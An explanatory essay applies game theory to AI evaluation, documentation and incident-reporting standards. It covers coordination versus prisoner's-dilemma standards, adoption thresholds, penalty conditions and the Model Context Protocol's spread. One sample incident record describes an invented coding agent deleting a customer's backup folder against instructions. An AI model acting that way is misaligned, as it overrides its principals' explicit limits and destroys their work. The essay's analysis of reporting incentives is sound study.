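# Voluntary and Enforced Standards for AI Evaluation and Reporting

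## What is being standardised, and what "voluntary", "de facto" and "de jure" mean

Standards for AI evaluation and reporting are agreed ways of testing AI models, describing them to outsiders and recording what goes wrong with them. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) already test their models and publish documents about them. But each does so largely in its own way, which makes it hard for customers and regulators to compare the companies' records.

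A government can order companies to use a common format for AI records. It is harder to tell whether rival developers will test, document and report in the same way without being forced to. Some standards do spread without enforcement. Drivers keep to one side of the road mainly because everyone else does, but many keep to the speed limit only because of the police. Whether developers adopt a common format voluntarily depends largely on which of these two rules it resembles.

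### Three kinds of record

An evaluation protocol is the full recipe for a test of a model: the tasks, the tools and prompts the model may use, the number of attempts, the scoring and the checks. For an invented model, Alder-3, the record of one test might read:

> The test consisted of 200 software-repair tasks. The model could use a code editor and a terminal but had no internet access. It had five attempts at each task, and the best one counted. Scoring was automatic, with a human check of 20 passes. The model solved 71% of the tasks.

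Most of that record consists of settings, and the result means little without them. Suppose that a rival, Birch, reports 40% on the same tasks with one attempt at each. Alder's 71% is higher, but it allowed five attempts at each task, so the two published figures don't show which model is better. A model with a 22% chance of solving each task on each try would solve about 71% of them in five independent tries, since 1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so Alder's rate on a single attempt could lie anywhere between 22% and 71%.

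Model documentation is what a developer writes about a model for outsiders, such as a model card, a longer system card or a form that the law requires. One entry might read:

> The model was trained on public web pages, licensed books, and conversations from users who agreed, with a cut-off of March 2026. It is known to be weaker in languages with little text online.

Comparisons of training data fail mostly because developers leave out information. A developer may omit the cut-off date, or write only that it used "a mixture of public and licensed data".

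An incident schema sets the fields, categories, severity levels and deadlines for reporting that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its instructions:

> Noticed: 4 May 2026. System: Alder-3 as a coding agent. Event: deleted a customer's backup folder against instructions. Harm: two days' work lost. Severity: 2 of 4. Sent to regulator: 6 May 2026.

If Birch uses a five-level scale, or counts only events that physically harmed someone, nobody can add the two companies' incident counts together.

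A shared format can also standardise a report's form without standardising its content. Form is which fields and methods the report uses, and content is whether the developer fills in the fields fully and truthfully. For example, Birch could adopt the same severity scale as Alder and still rate every event at 1.

### Who set the standard, and what happens to those who ignore it

The terms "voluntary", "de facto" and "de jure" describe both who set a standard (the market, a formal body or the state) and what happens to a company that ignores it. These are separate questions, though people often use the terms as if they marked points on a single scale from loose custom to law.

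A de facto standard is one in general use, whether or not an official body has adopted it. A de jure standard is one that a recognised body has adopted or a legislature has written into law, and it is compulsory only if the law requires it. A standard is voluntary if nobody is punished for not following it, though not following it can still have consequences. For example, a company that doesn't use a common file format may find that its customers cannot open its files.

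| Who set it | Ignoring it brings no penalty | Ignoring it brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The market | PDF as Adobe's own document format | Payment-card security rules, which shops must accept by contract |
| A formal body | PDF as an ISO standard | The US National Electrical Code, where a state has made it law |
| The state | The US government's AI Risk Management Framework | Speed limits |

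Whether a standard is compulsory does not depend simply on whether a private or an official body wrote it. Card companies wrote the payment-card security rules, but a shop that wants to take cards has little choice but to follow them. Companies may ignore the AI Risk Management Framework, even though a government agency wrote it.

ISO standards cause the most confusion. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. The definition does not mention penalties. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, adopts this definition. ISO (2019) tells people who draft its standards that the standards are "voluntary in nature" and that legislation always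 takes precedence over them.

Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a document is a "standard" if compliance is voluntary and a "technical regulation" if compliance is mandatory. An explanatory note adds that standards as defined by ISO/IEC may be either. The existence of an ISO standard therefore doesn't show whether anyone has to follow it.

A standard can be both de facto and de jure and still be voluntary. Adobe developed PDF and gave away the program for reading it, and PDF became the usual format for printable documents, which made it a de facto standard. ISO adopted PDF/A, a version for archives, in 2005 and Adobe's PDF 1.7, as ISO 32000-1, in 2008, which made PDF a de jure standard as well. Companies could still use other formats. Where a court or an archive requires PDF, the requirement comes from that institution's own rules.

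Four sets of official bodies matter most for AI:

- ISO and the IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) write voluntary international standards. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating and 25 observing countries in their joint AI committee, SC 42.
- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, write the standards that support the European Union's AI Act.
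- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and works on voluntary guidance within NIST, the US standards agency. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and publishes testing tools. It was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

Industry groups do similar work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, issues technical reports, and the engineering consortium MLCommons issues benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often function like formal standards, although they fall outside the ISO definition. A common format for AI records could easily come from one of these groups, or from a single developer whose template the others copy.

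### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Whether a standard needs a penalty depends on what each party gains by following it, and game theory provides terms for describing those gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) describes the field as the study of how rational players' choices together produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

A player is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, in this case usually a developer. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, with everything the player cares about included: sales, costs, reputation, fines. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest. In symbols, for every player *i* and every alternative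 choice *s*ᵢ,

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff, *s*ᵢ\* the player's equilibrium choice and *s*₋ᵢ\* the equilibrium choices of everyone else. No player can gain by changing course alone.

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to publish scores from one attempt per task or from five, and that customers read only comparisons in which both companies used the same number. Each company gets a payoff of 3 if their choices match and 1 if they differ. Each therefore does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both use one attempt and one where both use five. The companies would be equally content with either.

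Now suppose that customers ignore the settings and look for the bigger percentage. If both companies publish single-attempt scores, each still gets 3. If only one moves to five attempts, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both move, neither gains on the other and both pay for the extra computing, so each gets 2. Using five attempts is now the best choice whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to use five, even though both would be better off if they both published single-attempt scores.

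The two companies face the same choice of format in both cases. Only the customers' reading habits have changed, and with them the payoffs.

### Ullmann-Margalit's thesis

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), argued that certain types of social norm are possible solutions to problems that certain types of situation pose. Two of the types bear directly on standards. In a coordination problem the players' interests coincide and each wants to do what the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma each player gains by breaking a rule that all would be better off keeping. (The third type concerns norms that protect the better-placed party in an unequal situation.)

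Writers on standards often summarise this by saying that voluntary de facto standards typically solve coordination problems and enforced de jure standards solve prisoner's dilemmas. The claim tested here is that the same holds for AI records. The summary is simpler than the book's account, and the differences affect what the claim predicts.

Coordination norms can develop from repeated success, but for some new problems Ullmann-Margalit expected the solution to come from a norm "issued specifically for that purpose by some authority". A law can therefore settle a coordination problem, and its existence does not prove that anyone wanted to break the rule. *Where Do Norms Come From?* (Sunstein, 2015) recounts Ullmann-Margalit's view that coordination norms also involve social pressure, which "slightly" changes the players' payoffs in favour of the established solution. Sunstein thinks "slightly"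 understates the effect.

Norms for prisoner's dilemmas need "appropriate sanctions", which need not be legal. In one of the book's examples, two soldiers manning mortars under attack are each tempted to run, and both lose heavily if both do. Ullmann-Margalit considers three remedies: mines that make flight dangerous, military discipline, and a sense of honour. For AI developers, the counterpart of discipline might be a fine, which requires a de jure standard. The counterparts of the mines and honour, which do not, might be a customer who refuses to buy without an audit and a professional culture in which engineers would be ashamed to publish a doctored score.

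The philosopher Adrian Piper doubted that such remedies solve the dilemma at all. Two purely self-interested players can promise each other to hold back, but each gains by breaking the promise, so they face the same dilemma again. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, called this a "sealed dilemma" because the players can escape it only if something outside it, such as a norm, changes their motives. This is a serious objection to a theory of how norms emerge, but it does little to weaken a prediction about which standards need enforcement. If anything, it supports the prediction, since it implies that a bare agreement among rivals will not hold. Sunstein likewise suggests dropping the claims about origins and keeping the account of what norms do.

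Piper's second objection matters more for AI. Once a coordination norm exists, everyone knows what to do, but the norm does not explain how the players found it. The players need salience to find it, meaning a feature that makes one option stand out to all of them. Developers who would all gladly use the same format could therefore use different ones for years because no candidate stands out. This failure would look like unwillingness from outside, and the remedy would be an announcement, with no penalty attached, by someone they all heed.

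The thesis is easier to test if it leaves out who wrote the standard. If no developer would gain by departing alone from a common format, the format should last without penalties once it is established. The economist Peyton Young calls such rules self-enforcing and distinguishes them from rules that trigger sanctions against deviators. Lewisch (1995), in *Punishment, Public Law Enforcement, and the Protective State*, gives a test for self-enforcing rules called "no regret of choice", which is met when no player later wishes to have acted differently. If each developer would gain by departing, use of the format should decline until somebody penalises departures. Evidence that developers kept to a format for years at real expense to themselves, without pressure from law, customers or professional opinion, would count against the thesis.

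Roberts and Ziosi make a similar division in their research on technical standards. They separate standards that let products or organisations work together, which companies adopt with little encouragement, from standards that limit harm to others, which typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure. They put most AI standards in the second group, because one company's model works whether or not it matches anyone else's. Their interviewees reported low uptake of international AI standards, except for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from standards committees.

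That fits the thesis, but it is weak evidence. The study's main case was fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as methods, and there are no public data on which companies adopt which standards. The interviewees also said uptake is low because industry groups and government institutes publish so many overlapping documents that companies do not know which to follow, a reason unrelated to any temptation to cheat.

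## Standards that hold without enforcement

A coordination standard is one that each party wants to follow once it expects enough others to follow it. Such a standard is self-enforcing, so it is easy to keep, but it can be hard to start or replace.

### The driving game

Two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

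| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A keeps right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep left and A alone switches to the right, the cars collide and A's payoff falls from 1 to −10. B would lose just as much by switching alone, and the same is true for either driver if both keep right. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the drivers have no reason to prefer one over the other.

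In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin. If B is equally likely to be on either side, A's expected payoff is −4.5 whichever side A picks, so A cannot do better than toss a coin too. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if A thinks B is even slightly more likely to keep left, A should keep left, which gives B a stronger reason to do the same.

In the stable outcomes, each driver also wants the other not to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the term "coordination equilibrium" for an outcome with this property. Not every equilibrium has it. When Alder and Birch both publish five-attempt scores to impress customers who look only for the bigger percentage, each would prefer that its rival went back to reporting one-attempt scores. A practice can therefore be stable even when nobody in it wants the others to comply.

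### Focal points and conventions

The payoffs do not determine which side the drivers will choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked as well, but the station stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice it. Such an option is called a focal point, and it provides the salience that Piper thought players need. For AI records, a focal point might be the first template that a well-known developer publishes, or one that carries a government agency's name.

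The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built on Schelling's work to explain how people can share a rule that they never agreed on. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account, together with later work that builds on it, is arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis counts a regularity in people's behaviour as a convention if five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
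2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first regularity, that everyone would want all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

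The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. On an incident form, the order of the date and the system's name is arbitrary in this sense, but including a date is not, since a form without one would be worse for everybody. Most formats for AI records involve both kinds of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees and that almost everything is at least a little conventional.

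Another philosopher, Margaret Gilbert, objected that Lewis left out something essential, that people think they *ought* to follow conventions and rebuke those who don't. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, so others will tend to reproach or distrust them. Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make the norm part of what a convention is.

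Whichever definition is right, people may punish others for breaking a rule that would last without punishment. Police can fine drivers for using the wrong side of the road, but nearly everyone would keep to the usual side even without the fines.

### Sweden's change of side

Sweden drove on the left until 1967. Its neighbours drove on the right, and about 5 million vehicles crossed its land borders each year. More than 90% of Swedish drivers already had cars suited to right-hand traffic, with the steering wheel on the left, so they had a poor view when overtaking. Even so, 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum chose to keep left. Parliament approved the switch to the right anyway in 1963.

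A driver who agreed with Parliament couldn't move to the right early without causing a collision. Everyone had to switch at the same moment and expect everyone else to do the same. The government spent four years on public education, and the campaign logo appeared on milk cartons and underwear. Workers covered new traffic signals with black plastic and new road markings with black tape. On Sunday 3 September the government banned non-essential traffic from 01:00 to 06:00. Any vehicle still on the road had to stop at 04:50, cross carefully to the right, stop again and wait until 05:00.

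The next day Sweden had 125 reported traffic accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on previous Mondays. Drivers who had voted to keep driving on the left now drove on the right because everyone else did. The state was needed to move people from one equilibrium to the other, but it did not have to force them to stay there. Ullmann-Margalit gave this role to an authority that issues a norm for a new coordination problem.

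When Sweden switched to driving on the right, its railways and the Stockholm metro kept running on the left, and they still do. Trains don't meet cars head-on, so they had nothing to gain by matching them. Road accidents fell after the switch, but by 1969 accident rates were back at their earlier level. The lasting benefit was that Swedish roads matched the neighbours' roads and Swedish cars. It is much less clear that driving on the right was safer in itself.

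### How many adopters are enough?

With more than two players, each has to consider how many others will follow the standard. Suppose that a developer can keep its own format, which is worth *s* to it, or switch to a common one. The common format is worth *v* by itself, plus *b* for each other developer that uses it, and switching costs *k*. If *m* other developers use the common format, switching pays when

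*v* + *bm* − *k* ≥ *s*, or equivalently *m* ≥ (*s* + *k* − *v*)/*b*.

In an example with ten developers, *s* = 6, *v* = 3, *b* = 1 and *k* = 2, all in units of $100,000. The threshold is (6 + 2 − 3)/1 = 5.

| Others using the common format | Payoff from switching | Payoff from own format | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | Keep own |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Keep own |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Keep own |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | Switch (just worth it) |
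| 9 | 10 | 6 | Switch |

Now suppose a trade association persuades four of the ten to switch. Each of the other six would get 5 by switching but 6 by staying put, so adoption stalls, even though each of the ten would get 10 if everyone switched.

The four don't return to their old formats either, because switching back would cost them *k* again. They stay as long as *v* + *bm* ≥ *s* − *k*, which here requires only one other adopter (*m* ≥ 1), whereas a developer needs five others before it will join. Between those two thresholds no developer switches in either direction, so a half-adopted format can last for years.

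The tipping point is five adopters, because a sixth developer would then see five others and switch, and the rest would follow. Once four have switched, paying one hesitant developer $100,000 would be enough to reach it. Starting from zero is more expensive. If each developer looks only at how many have already switched, a sponsor must cover gaps of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, or $1.5 million in all. But if all ten firmly expect the other nine to switch, the sponsor doesn't have to pay anything, because each compares 10 with 6. An announcement by someone all the developers listen to can therefore replace a subsidy.

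A sponsor can also lower the threshold, for example by providing free conversion software. If the software cut *k* from 2 to 0, the threshold would fall from five adopters to three.

Developers differ in how many others must adopt a format before they will. If the first of ten will adopt it alone, the second needs one other adopter, the third needs two, and so on up to nine, adoption spreads one company at a time until all ten have joined. But if the fourth developer needs four others instead of three, adoption stops at three companies. Because one slightly more cautious firm can make this much difference, the number of adopters is a poor guide to how much developers like a format.

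The formula treats every adopter as equally valuable, although matching the market leader is usually worth more than matching a start-up. It also assumes that *b* is positive. For AI records, *b* is positive only if somebody uses the matching records, for example a customer who compares two companies' test results. If nobody does, *b* is zero, and adoption by more rivals gives a developer no added reason to join.

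### Network effects, inertia and QWERTY

Economists call the benefit *b* a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each one becomes more useful when more people have telephones. The effect is indirect for computers, which become more useful when more people have the same model because programmers then write more software for it.

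In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers form expectations about how large each company's network will be, and the companies then compete. These expectations must turn out to be correct, but more than one set of expectations could meet that condition, so a company can win because buyers expected it to. The model also predicts that small companies will tend to want compatibility through a common standard. Companies with large networks or strong reputations will tend to resist it, even where society would gain, because it gives smaller rivals access to the benefits of size. Applied to AI, this implies that the market leader should be the most reluctant to adopt a common format.

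*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether an industry can get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available. If all companies prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they switch, since the first to move can count on the rest to follow. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, two companies may each be willing to follow the other but not to go first, so both wait. The paper calls this "excess inertia". Talking cures it when both companies prefer the new standard, but can make it worse when their preferences differ.

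The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), argues that typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. On this account, the world was stuck with an inferior standard.

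In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the Navy study badly controlled and noted that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. They preferred a 1956 trial for the US General Services Administration, in which typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. After that, typists who received further QWERTY training improved more than the Dvorak group.

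Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing about keyboards, and QWERTY is not good evidence that markets lock in bad standards. They dispute how much anyone lost by using QWERTY, but their criticism leaves David's explanation of how typists and offices came to use the same layout largely intact. Likewise, if a common AI format lasts for decades, its survival won't show whether it is excellent or merely the one everybody learned first.

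### When each prefers its own standard

Developers may agree that they need a common format but disagree about which one. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a template for describing models. Both gain if they use the same one, but the company whose template they choose avoids rewriting its documents.

| | Birch uses Alder's template | Birch uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder uses its own** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
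| **Alder uses Birch's template** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. Either template is stable once both companies use it. If both use Alder's, Birch gets 2 and would get only 1 by going back to its own, so it stays without enforcement. Agreeing on a template is difficult because each company has a reason to hold out, hoping the other will give way.

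The game also has an equilibrium in which each company insists on its own template with a probability of ¾. Their templates then differ five times in eight, and each company gets 1.5 on average. If they settle on one template instead, even the company that gives up its own gets 2. If both agree to let a coin toss choose the template, each gets 2.5 on average. The game theorist Robert Aumann named this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives traffic lights as another example, since drivers at a crossing all act on the same signal.

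Focal points can also help people coordinate when their preferences conflict. In another of Schelling's informal experiments, two players had to name heads or tails without communicating. They won something only if they matched, but one player stood to gain more from heads and the other from tails. Of the 22 players who preferred heads, 16 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who preferred tails. Most of the second group accepted the smaller prize because heads was the obvious choice and they expected the other player to see that too.

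Developers can use the same methods. They can accept the best-known template, ask a neutral body to choose one, or combine the candidates so that nobody wins outright. Whichever method they use, the resulting standard will hold without fines.

### When adoption depends on trust

Other standards are costly and worthwhile only if everyone adopts them. Suppose Alder and Birch are considering an expensive set of shared tests that customers will trust only if both companies run them.

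| | Birch adopts | Birch does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder adopts** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder does not** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after an example from Jean-Jacques Rousseau that Lewis included among his coordination problems. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well, but if even one leaves to catch a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Everyone adopting and nobody adopting are both equilibria, and everybody prefers the first. But adopting is risky, while not adopting guarantees a payoff of 3.

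Alder should adopt if it thinks the probability *p* that Birch will adopt satisfies 5*p* ≥ 3, so *p* must be at least 60%. This requirement is much harder to meet with more companies. If ten developers must all adopt, and each of the other nine is 95% likely to do so independently of the rest, the chance that all nine adopt is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, which is barely enough. If each is 90% likely, the chance falls to 39%, and Alder should not adopt.

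A developer that holds back here fears being the only one to adopt the standard. It would adopt if it were sure the others would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still hold back to take advantage of them. Companies could provide that assurance by signing a pledge that takes effect only when all of them have signed, with some way to check that each has kept it.

Repetition can help too. Stefania Bortolotti, Giovanna Devetag and Andreas Ortmann (2016) had groups sort and count coins for a bonus that depended on the errors of each group's worst performer. Groups failed to coordinate at first, but about 80% succeeded when they played again. AI developers release new models several times a year, so they have many chances to see what the others do. But the participants could improve by taking a little more care, while a developer may have to rebuild its testing.

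The philosopher Seumas Miller pointed out that hunting rabbits is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because a rabbit hunter doesn't care what the other hunters do. The same is true when every developer in an industry uses its own tests. Nobody is attached to the general practice, so a credible plan to change it might meet less resistance than its long history suggests.

### The Model Context Protocol

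AI developers have already adopted one common format in the way this theory predicts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as calendars, databases and code repositories. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. Connecting five AI assistants to 100 tools would therefore take up to 500 separate connectors. With a common protocol, each assistant and each tool needs only one, for a total of 105.

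Under MCP, the owner of a tool runs a program called an MCP server, which holds a description of what the tool can do and how to call it. An AI application requests the description and gives it to the model. If the model chooses the tool, the application sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as open-source software on 25 November 2024. OpenAI already had its own ways of connecting models to tools, but on 26 March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support for MCP. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival. Google followed in April. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google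 DeepMind, calling MCP "a good protocol". In December, two Google Cloud engineering leaders, Bachman and Berenberg (2025), called it "a common standard" in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among its first top-tier members. That tier costs $350,000, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The foundation counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers at the time (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) and reported 305 member organisations on 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

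Use of MCP has grown quickly. Two of the protocol's lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) that its software kits were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier. That is roughly eightfold growth, or tenfold using the figure of 68 million for November 2025 that the foundation's Angie Jones gives in *MCP is Growing Up*. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but tool calls have also increased. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January.

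No law required any of this, but the threshold formula may explain why rivals joined anyway. Free software kits kept *k* low. The benefit *b* was mostly indirect, because each new assistant gave tool owners another reason to build a server, which in turn made the protocol more useful to every assistant. A developer that left now would cut its customers off from thousands of tools and gain little.

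Katz and Shapiro's prediction that the company with the most users will be the most inclined to resist a rival's standard fits less well. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude in early 2025, yet OpenAI adopted Anthropic's MCP within four months. The network that mattered was probably the tools, which developers were already building for MCP. OpenAI gained access to them without giving up its users.

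OpenAI and Google adopted MCP at least eight months before it moved to a neutral foundation, so the move did not cause the main adoptions, but it may have helped later cooperation. OpenAI had its own software for showing buttons, charts and forms inside a chat, and a separate community project, MCP-UI, did a similar job. This could have become a battle of the sexes, in which each side wants a common standard but prefers its own. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic built on both to create a single extension, MCP Apps, which they launched in January 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has an interest in the claim, credits its neutral governance for this.

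A revision of the protocol on 28 July 2026 removed the need for servers to keep track of earlier requests, and some older programs could not work with the new version without an adapter. Unlike drivers in a country that changes which side of the road it uses, users did not all have to switch at once, because software can support two versions at the same time. The maintainers also promised to keep the features they were retiring for at least twelve months. Monthly downloads had recently passed 400 million when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* described the revision, and they kept rising afterwards.

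Imitation without a written standard has worked less well. Many companies copied OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, the format programs use to exchange messages with its models, because so much software already used it, but nobody had defined exactly what a copy should match. Willison complained of "dozens of slightly incompatible implementations" and asked for a written specification with compliance tests.

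MCP is an unusually easy case because a mismatch is immediately obvious when the tool doesn't connect. A test report with unusual settings can still look normal, and its author may not suffer for the difference. Even within MCP, companies have a strong reason to follow only the parts of the standard that make connections work. The specification also sets security requirements, but a carelessly secured server can connect just as well as a safe one, and its owner avoids the extra work. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model".

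## Standards that each party gains by breaking

An obligation standard is one that each party would gain by breaking but wants the others to follow. Shared expectations can't keep it in place, because a party that expects everyone else to comply still does better by cheating. Parties will comply only if cheating brings a penalty, such as a fine, lost customers or retaliation by rivals.

### Full or selective reporting

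Two companies, Alder and Birch, each run 20 safety tests on a new model and get a few bad results. Each company can publish all 20 results or leave out the bad ones, and customers can't tell how many tests it ran. The table shows each company's profit per release in millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

| | Birch reports fully | Birch reports selectively |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder reports fully** | 30, 30 | 5, 40 |
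| **Alder reports selectively** | 40, 5 | 20, 20 |

If Birch reports fully, Alder earns $10 million more by hiding its bad results, because its model looks safer and some of Birch's customers switch to Alder. If Birch reports selectively, Alder earns $15 million more by doing the same, because otherwise it would be the only company with visible failures. Birch faces the same choice, so both report selectively. Customers learn to discount both reports, and each company earns $20 million instead of the $30 million it would have earned if both had reported fully.

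Game theorists label the four payoffs *T* (temptation, 40), *R* (reward, 30), *P* (punishment, 20) and *S* (the sucker's payoff, 5). A game of this form is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

Speed limits work in much the same way. Drivers who speed get home sooner, while other people bear much of the added risk, but they would still rather everyone else slowed down. Driving on the wrong side of the road, by contrast, endangers the driver who does it. It is also easier to spot than speeding, which takes a camera or a radar gun to prove. Selective reporting is even harder to spot than speeding, because a report that leaves out three tests can look exactly like a complete one.

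Payoffs include motives such as professional pride, so a developer whose engineers would resign over a doctored report may not face a prisoner's dilemma.

### When a penalty is large enough

Let *G* be a company's gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance that someone catches it and *F* the penalty. On average, breaking the rule brings *G* − *pF*, so the penalty deters a company that cares only about its expected profit when

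*pF* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *G*/*F*.

In the reporting game, *G* is $10 million if the rival reports fully and $15 million if it doesn't, so an expected penalty of $15 million or more makes full reporting the best choice in either case. With an expected penalty of $12 million, a company earns $30 million by reporting fully and $28 million by cheating if its rival reports fully, but $5 million by reporting fully and $8 million by cheating if its rival cheats. This penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each company complies if it is confident that the other will. A regulator with modest powers may therefore get good results if it first convinces companies that their rivals are complying. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests enforcing first against the most visible companies, since compliance can spread on its own once enough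 companies comply.

A cap on fines can make deterrence impossible. Suppose a law caps the fine at $1 million and a large company gains $10 million by hiding its bad results. The formula requires *p* ≥ 10, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the company would profit even if the regulator caught it every time. A start-up that gains only $50,000 from the same omission is deterred once its chance of being caught reaches 5%. If the cap were instead 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a $600 million fine. A 1.7% chance of being caught would then be enough to deter it from hiding results for a $10 million gain, provided the regulator imposed the maximum.

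A developer caught breaking a standard can lose sales as well as pay a fine. In the compliance game in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company complies if doing so costs less than *p*(*F* + *L*), where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine and *L* is any further loss, such as lost sales. If exposure costs the large company $49 million in sales on top of its $1 million fine, a 20% chance of detection creates an expected loss of $10 million, which is enough to deter it. Doubling the fine would raise the expected loss only to $10.2 million, while doubling the chance of detection would raise it to $20 million. This is one reason to agree with the book's conclusion that detection matters more than the size of the fine.

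The required chance of detection also depends on when the audit takes place. In the model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a company that fails an audit also loses what it hoped to gain from the misleading report. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to write, the condition becomes *p*(*G* + *L*) ≥ *G*, where *L* now stands for all the losses that follow detection. With a gain of $10 million and losses of $50 million, the required chance of detection falls from 20% to about 17%. This version suits an audit that takes place before a model goes on sale, because a developer caught a year later may already have its customers.

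*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through a case in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in a control it inspects. The chance of finding a given fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, over three annual audits. Either figure would deter the large company in the example, but the calculation assumes that the auditor has a list of all 20 controls. A test that a developer ran and never mentioned would not be on that list, so the chance of finding it may be close to zero unless the auditor can read the developer's test logs.

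### Enforcers need incentives too

The penalty condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors also respond to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the "paradox of penalties". Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a violation is worth 4. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if at least a quarter of companies are cheating. If fewer cheat, inspectors stop inspecting and companies start cheating again. Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate needed to deter companies, so inspectors inspect half as often, and a quarter of companies still cheat. A law that fixes the number of audits in advance avoids this problem, because auditors can't cut back when they expect to find little.

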